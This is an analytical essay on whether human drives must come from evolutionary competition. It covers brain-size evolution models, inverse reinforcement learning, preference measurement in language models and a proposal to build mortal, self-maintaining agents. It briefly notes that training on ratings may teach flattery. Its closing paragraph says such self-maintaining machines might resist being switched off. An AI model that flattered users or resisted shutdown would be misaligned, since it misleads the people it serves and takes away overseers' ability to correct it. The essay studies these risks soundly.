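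McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains why competition does so badly. When one individual becomes more skilled, rivals may do the same, so the extra skill brings in little extra food. Tasks such as cracking nuts don't get harder as individuals become better at them. This counts against premise 4 of the competition argument, that rivals are valuable because they keep getting harder to beat. In the model, improving rivals can make a large brain a disadvantage, and some arms races end with brain size going up and down or collapsing.

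Human-sized brains evolved in the model only if individuals kept benefiting from learning as they became more skilled. Culture could make this possible, because a young person who has mastered the basics can keep learning from other people. But the model doesn't represent culture explicitly, and McElreath points out that some of its results are sensitive to details. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues give learning the main role, arguing that evolution favoured brains for their ability to store and manage information, including information learned from others.

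Later versions kept the 60%, 30% and 10% shares but changed the explanation. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) found no direct selection for brain size. Brains grew because the genetic changes that enlarged them also tended to increase the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) therefore describes human brain size as a by-product of selection for fertility.

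This result partly reflects how González-Forero and Gómez-Robles set up their model. It holds survival constant and makes fertility depend directly on follicles alone, so selection could not act directly on anything else, although the brain still helps its owner obtain food. The model also matches some species better than others. For *Homo habilis*, it reaches the correct adult brain size only after swinging between 400 g and almost 1,000 g. They call their answer relatively uncertain because they have only one model.

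### What brain size says about drives

A mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, but the animal still gets hungry, avoids predators and looks for mates. A larger brain can help an animal get what it wants without changing what it wants. Models of brain size can therefore help explain why intelligence evolved, but they are of little use in explaining where drives came from.

*Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* makes the related point that group size results from traits such as sociability, tolerance and aggression. Those traits are much closer to what Hotz wants to capture, but comparing brain size with group size doesn't measure them.

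Whether Hotz is right about origins also depends on what he means by competition. In natural selection, some individuals leave more descendants than others, even if they never meet. If he means this, he is almost certainly right that competition produced our inborn drives. But if he means that people became intelligent mainly by outwitting each other, the evidence from primates is mixed and the model of human brain growth counts against him.

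### Inferring goals from behaviour

Engineers who want to copy human drives could try to work them out from what people do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it the best. If $\pi_h$ is a person's policy and $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π under reward R, the simplest version looks for an R such that:

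$$J_R(\pi_h) \ge J_R(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Many rewards can satisfy this condition. A reward of zero for everything always does, because every policy then earns the same. The same action can also fit two sensible goals:

- A driver slows down outside a school because she wants to protect children.
- A driver slows down outside a school because she wants to avoid a fine.

An observer could distinguish these by watching what she does after the council removes the speed camera.

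Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a deeper problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the *planner*, a rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Suppose the addict in Hotz's post buys the drug whenever he can. At least three combinations of reward and planner fit:

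| Reward for buying | Reward for not buying | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the action with the highest reward | He buys |
| −1 | 0 | Choose the action with the lowest reward | He buys |
| 0 | 0 | Buy whenever possible, whatever the reward | He buys |

All three predict the same behaviour, so further observation cannot show which is right. The second seems absurd, but we can't rely on choosing the simplest explanation to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some badly wrong combinations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. A more believable account, in which the addict wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings, is likely to be more complicated because it has to describe how he goes wrong.

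To prefer that account, we need an assumption that we can't get from behaviour alone. For example, we might give more weight to what people say about their lives when calm than to what they do during a craving. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time, and engineers can build them into a machine. The result limits what anyone can learn from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that a machine would have to repeat evolution to acquire human drives.

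The problem also matters more for how a machine behaves than for what it can do. A machine can learn to drive by imitating a taxi driver, even if it can't identify which of her habits she regrets. But a machine that pursues people's goals much more effectively than they do must identify those goals correctly, or it might, for example, become very effective at supplying an addict with drugs.

### Human preferences in language models

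Language models learn from records of what people do and also from what people write about their hopes, their regrets and their reasons for forgiving a friend who relapses. These statements are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, but the statements contain many of the assumptions people use to understand one another.

In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in almost every experiment. But a model can predict a choice without identifying whether it was a mistake, so even perfect predictions of the addict's behaviour would not show which row of the table was right.

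Another approach is to look for preferences in the models' own answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they were ranking the outcomes on a single scale. Some of the rankings were objectionable, such as those that valued human lives differently depending on the country. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that the preferences models express can change considerably with the way a question is presented, so a consistent ranking in one format may not reflect a stable preference.

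Training on people's ratings also helps, but it may teach a machine to flatter, and Aouad and colleagues found in 2026 that its returns diminish. Text and feedback therefore give a machine a useful but unreliable approximation of human preferences, without any competition for survival.

Even a perfect approximation of human drives might not be the same as having them. A model can produce an explanation of why a hungry person steals bread, but no need for food builds up in it between conversations.

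### Engineers in place of evolution

It is tempting to compare the training of a neural network to evolution, and the finished network to a human brain. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks it is better to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, learning during a lifetime to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system. Evolution has no counterpart in this comparison except the engineers themselves. Byrnes argues as follows:

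1. Engineers who borrow from nature rarely imitate evolution. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not run an automated search over generations of wings.
2. Automated search is best for finding things that are complicated but quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run.
3. So people will design the main learning algorithm, perhaps leaving some settings to automated search.
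4. They will mostly ignore the brain's system of rewards and write their own, starting with something easy and adjusting it by trial and error.

Slow tests limit how much a search can learn, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose developers can test 1,000 learning algorithms at once, and each test takes a month. Choosing the best of them each month provides at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), or 120 bits a year. Byrnes puts the human genome at under a gigabyte, which is up to 8 billion bits. Perhaps only a small part of the genome concerns rewards, but a search this slow could not design anything very complicated from scratch.

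Evolution's slowness is also a poor guide to how long engineers will need. For early humans, sharing ideas and listening to them were each of little use without the other, but a machine can start with the ideas people have already written down.

One of Byrnes's readers cited a 2021 study in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately included this method among the algorithms the search could find. He estimated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, while people would have written the thousands of lines of surrounding code.

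A better reply is that automated search has already produced a learning algorithm nobody designed. GPT-3 developed the ability to learn from examples in its prompt as training reduced its prediction error. Byrnes didn't think this was the right kind of learning for AGI, partly because GPT-3 could handle only a limited amount of text at once, so it couldn't keep building on what it had learned.

Progress since 2021, including GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games and DiscoRL's learned update rule, has strengthened this reply. Byrnes could still point out that people designed the networks and most of the surrounding system, but he can no longer say that such searches have not produced leading results.

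However, this reply does not help Hotz, because predicting text is not a struggle for survival, and in DiscoRL people chose the scores the agents had to raise. Engineers may leave more of the design to automated search than Byrnes expected, but they can still write the goal for that search.

Byrnes's argument is about how people will build a capable machine, but he says he has no idea whether a system designed this way would be easier or harder to make safe than one produced by automated search.

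### The argument from mortality

If a machine's goals can be almost anything that is easy to write, it may have no reason to look after itself or anyone else. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think this is a serious gap. They want agents that can suffer damage and die, because they believe these conditions lead to general ability and concern for others.

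In most simulations, an agent that fails starts again with its sensors and motors intact. A *mortal* agent can enter states it can never recover from, and drifts towards them unless it acts. A *vulnerable* agent can also lose some of its ability to see, move or learn. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such an agent needs a drive to maintain itself, and that the best long-term way to do so is to keep many options open.

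*Empowerment* measures an agent's options, or roughly how much its actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If damage leaves it able to reach only two, it has 1 bit, and if it can't move at all, it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Death also reduces empowerment to zero, because no action makes any difference.

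An agent has to understand how its body and surroundings work to preserve its options, and Christov-Moore and colleagues expect this understanding to carry over to new situations. Other agents can also increase or reduce its options, so helping them can be worthwhile. For example, a robot that depends on a partner to repair its wheels has a reason to keep the partner working.

General ability doesn't seem to require mortality. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have a model of its environment, wherever its goals come from. Fear of a breakdown might give a robot a reason to learn how its wheels work, but so might a reward for delivering parcels all year. Language models have also acquired broad abilities without needing to keep themselves alive.

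The argument for care has a different weakness. A robot that helps its partner only because it needs the partner to repair it may stop helping once it can repair itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect that agents that come to rely on each other will distinguish less sharply between themselves and others, so an agent's concern for itself will come to include its partner.

Their paper proposes ways to make simulated agents vulnerable, such as wearing out their motors or making their eyesight depend on their energy. It reports no experiments of its own but cites simulations by other researchers. In one, an agent gave up some of its freedom of movement to give a pet more, although nobody had rewarded it for helping. This happened only when the agent's representation of the world included the pet's state.

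In another simulation, which the paper presents as the most relevant to care, two agents had to keep their internal states within safe limits to survive. Observing its partner's condition was not enough to make an agent help; it helped only when the programmers made the partner's distress part of its own drive. This is evidence that engineers can program a simple form of care, but also evidence against the idea that mortality alone produces it. Because the agents were simulated, the results do not show that a physical body is necessary.

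Even if Christov-Moore and colleagues are right, engineers would not have to repeat evolution, because the researchers propose designing machines with a drive for self-maintenance. They acknowledge that such machines might resist being switched off, but they think a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. The risk comes directly from the drive for self-maintenance, but the benefit, at least in the simulation with two agents, depended on a second drive that programmers had to add separately.
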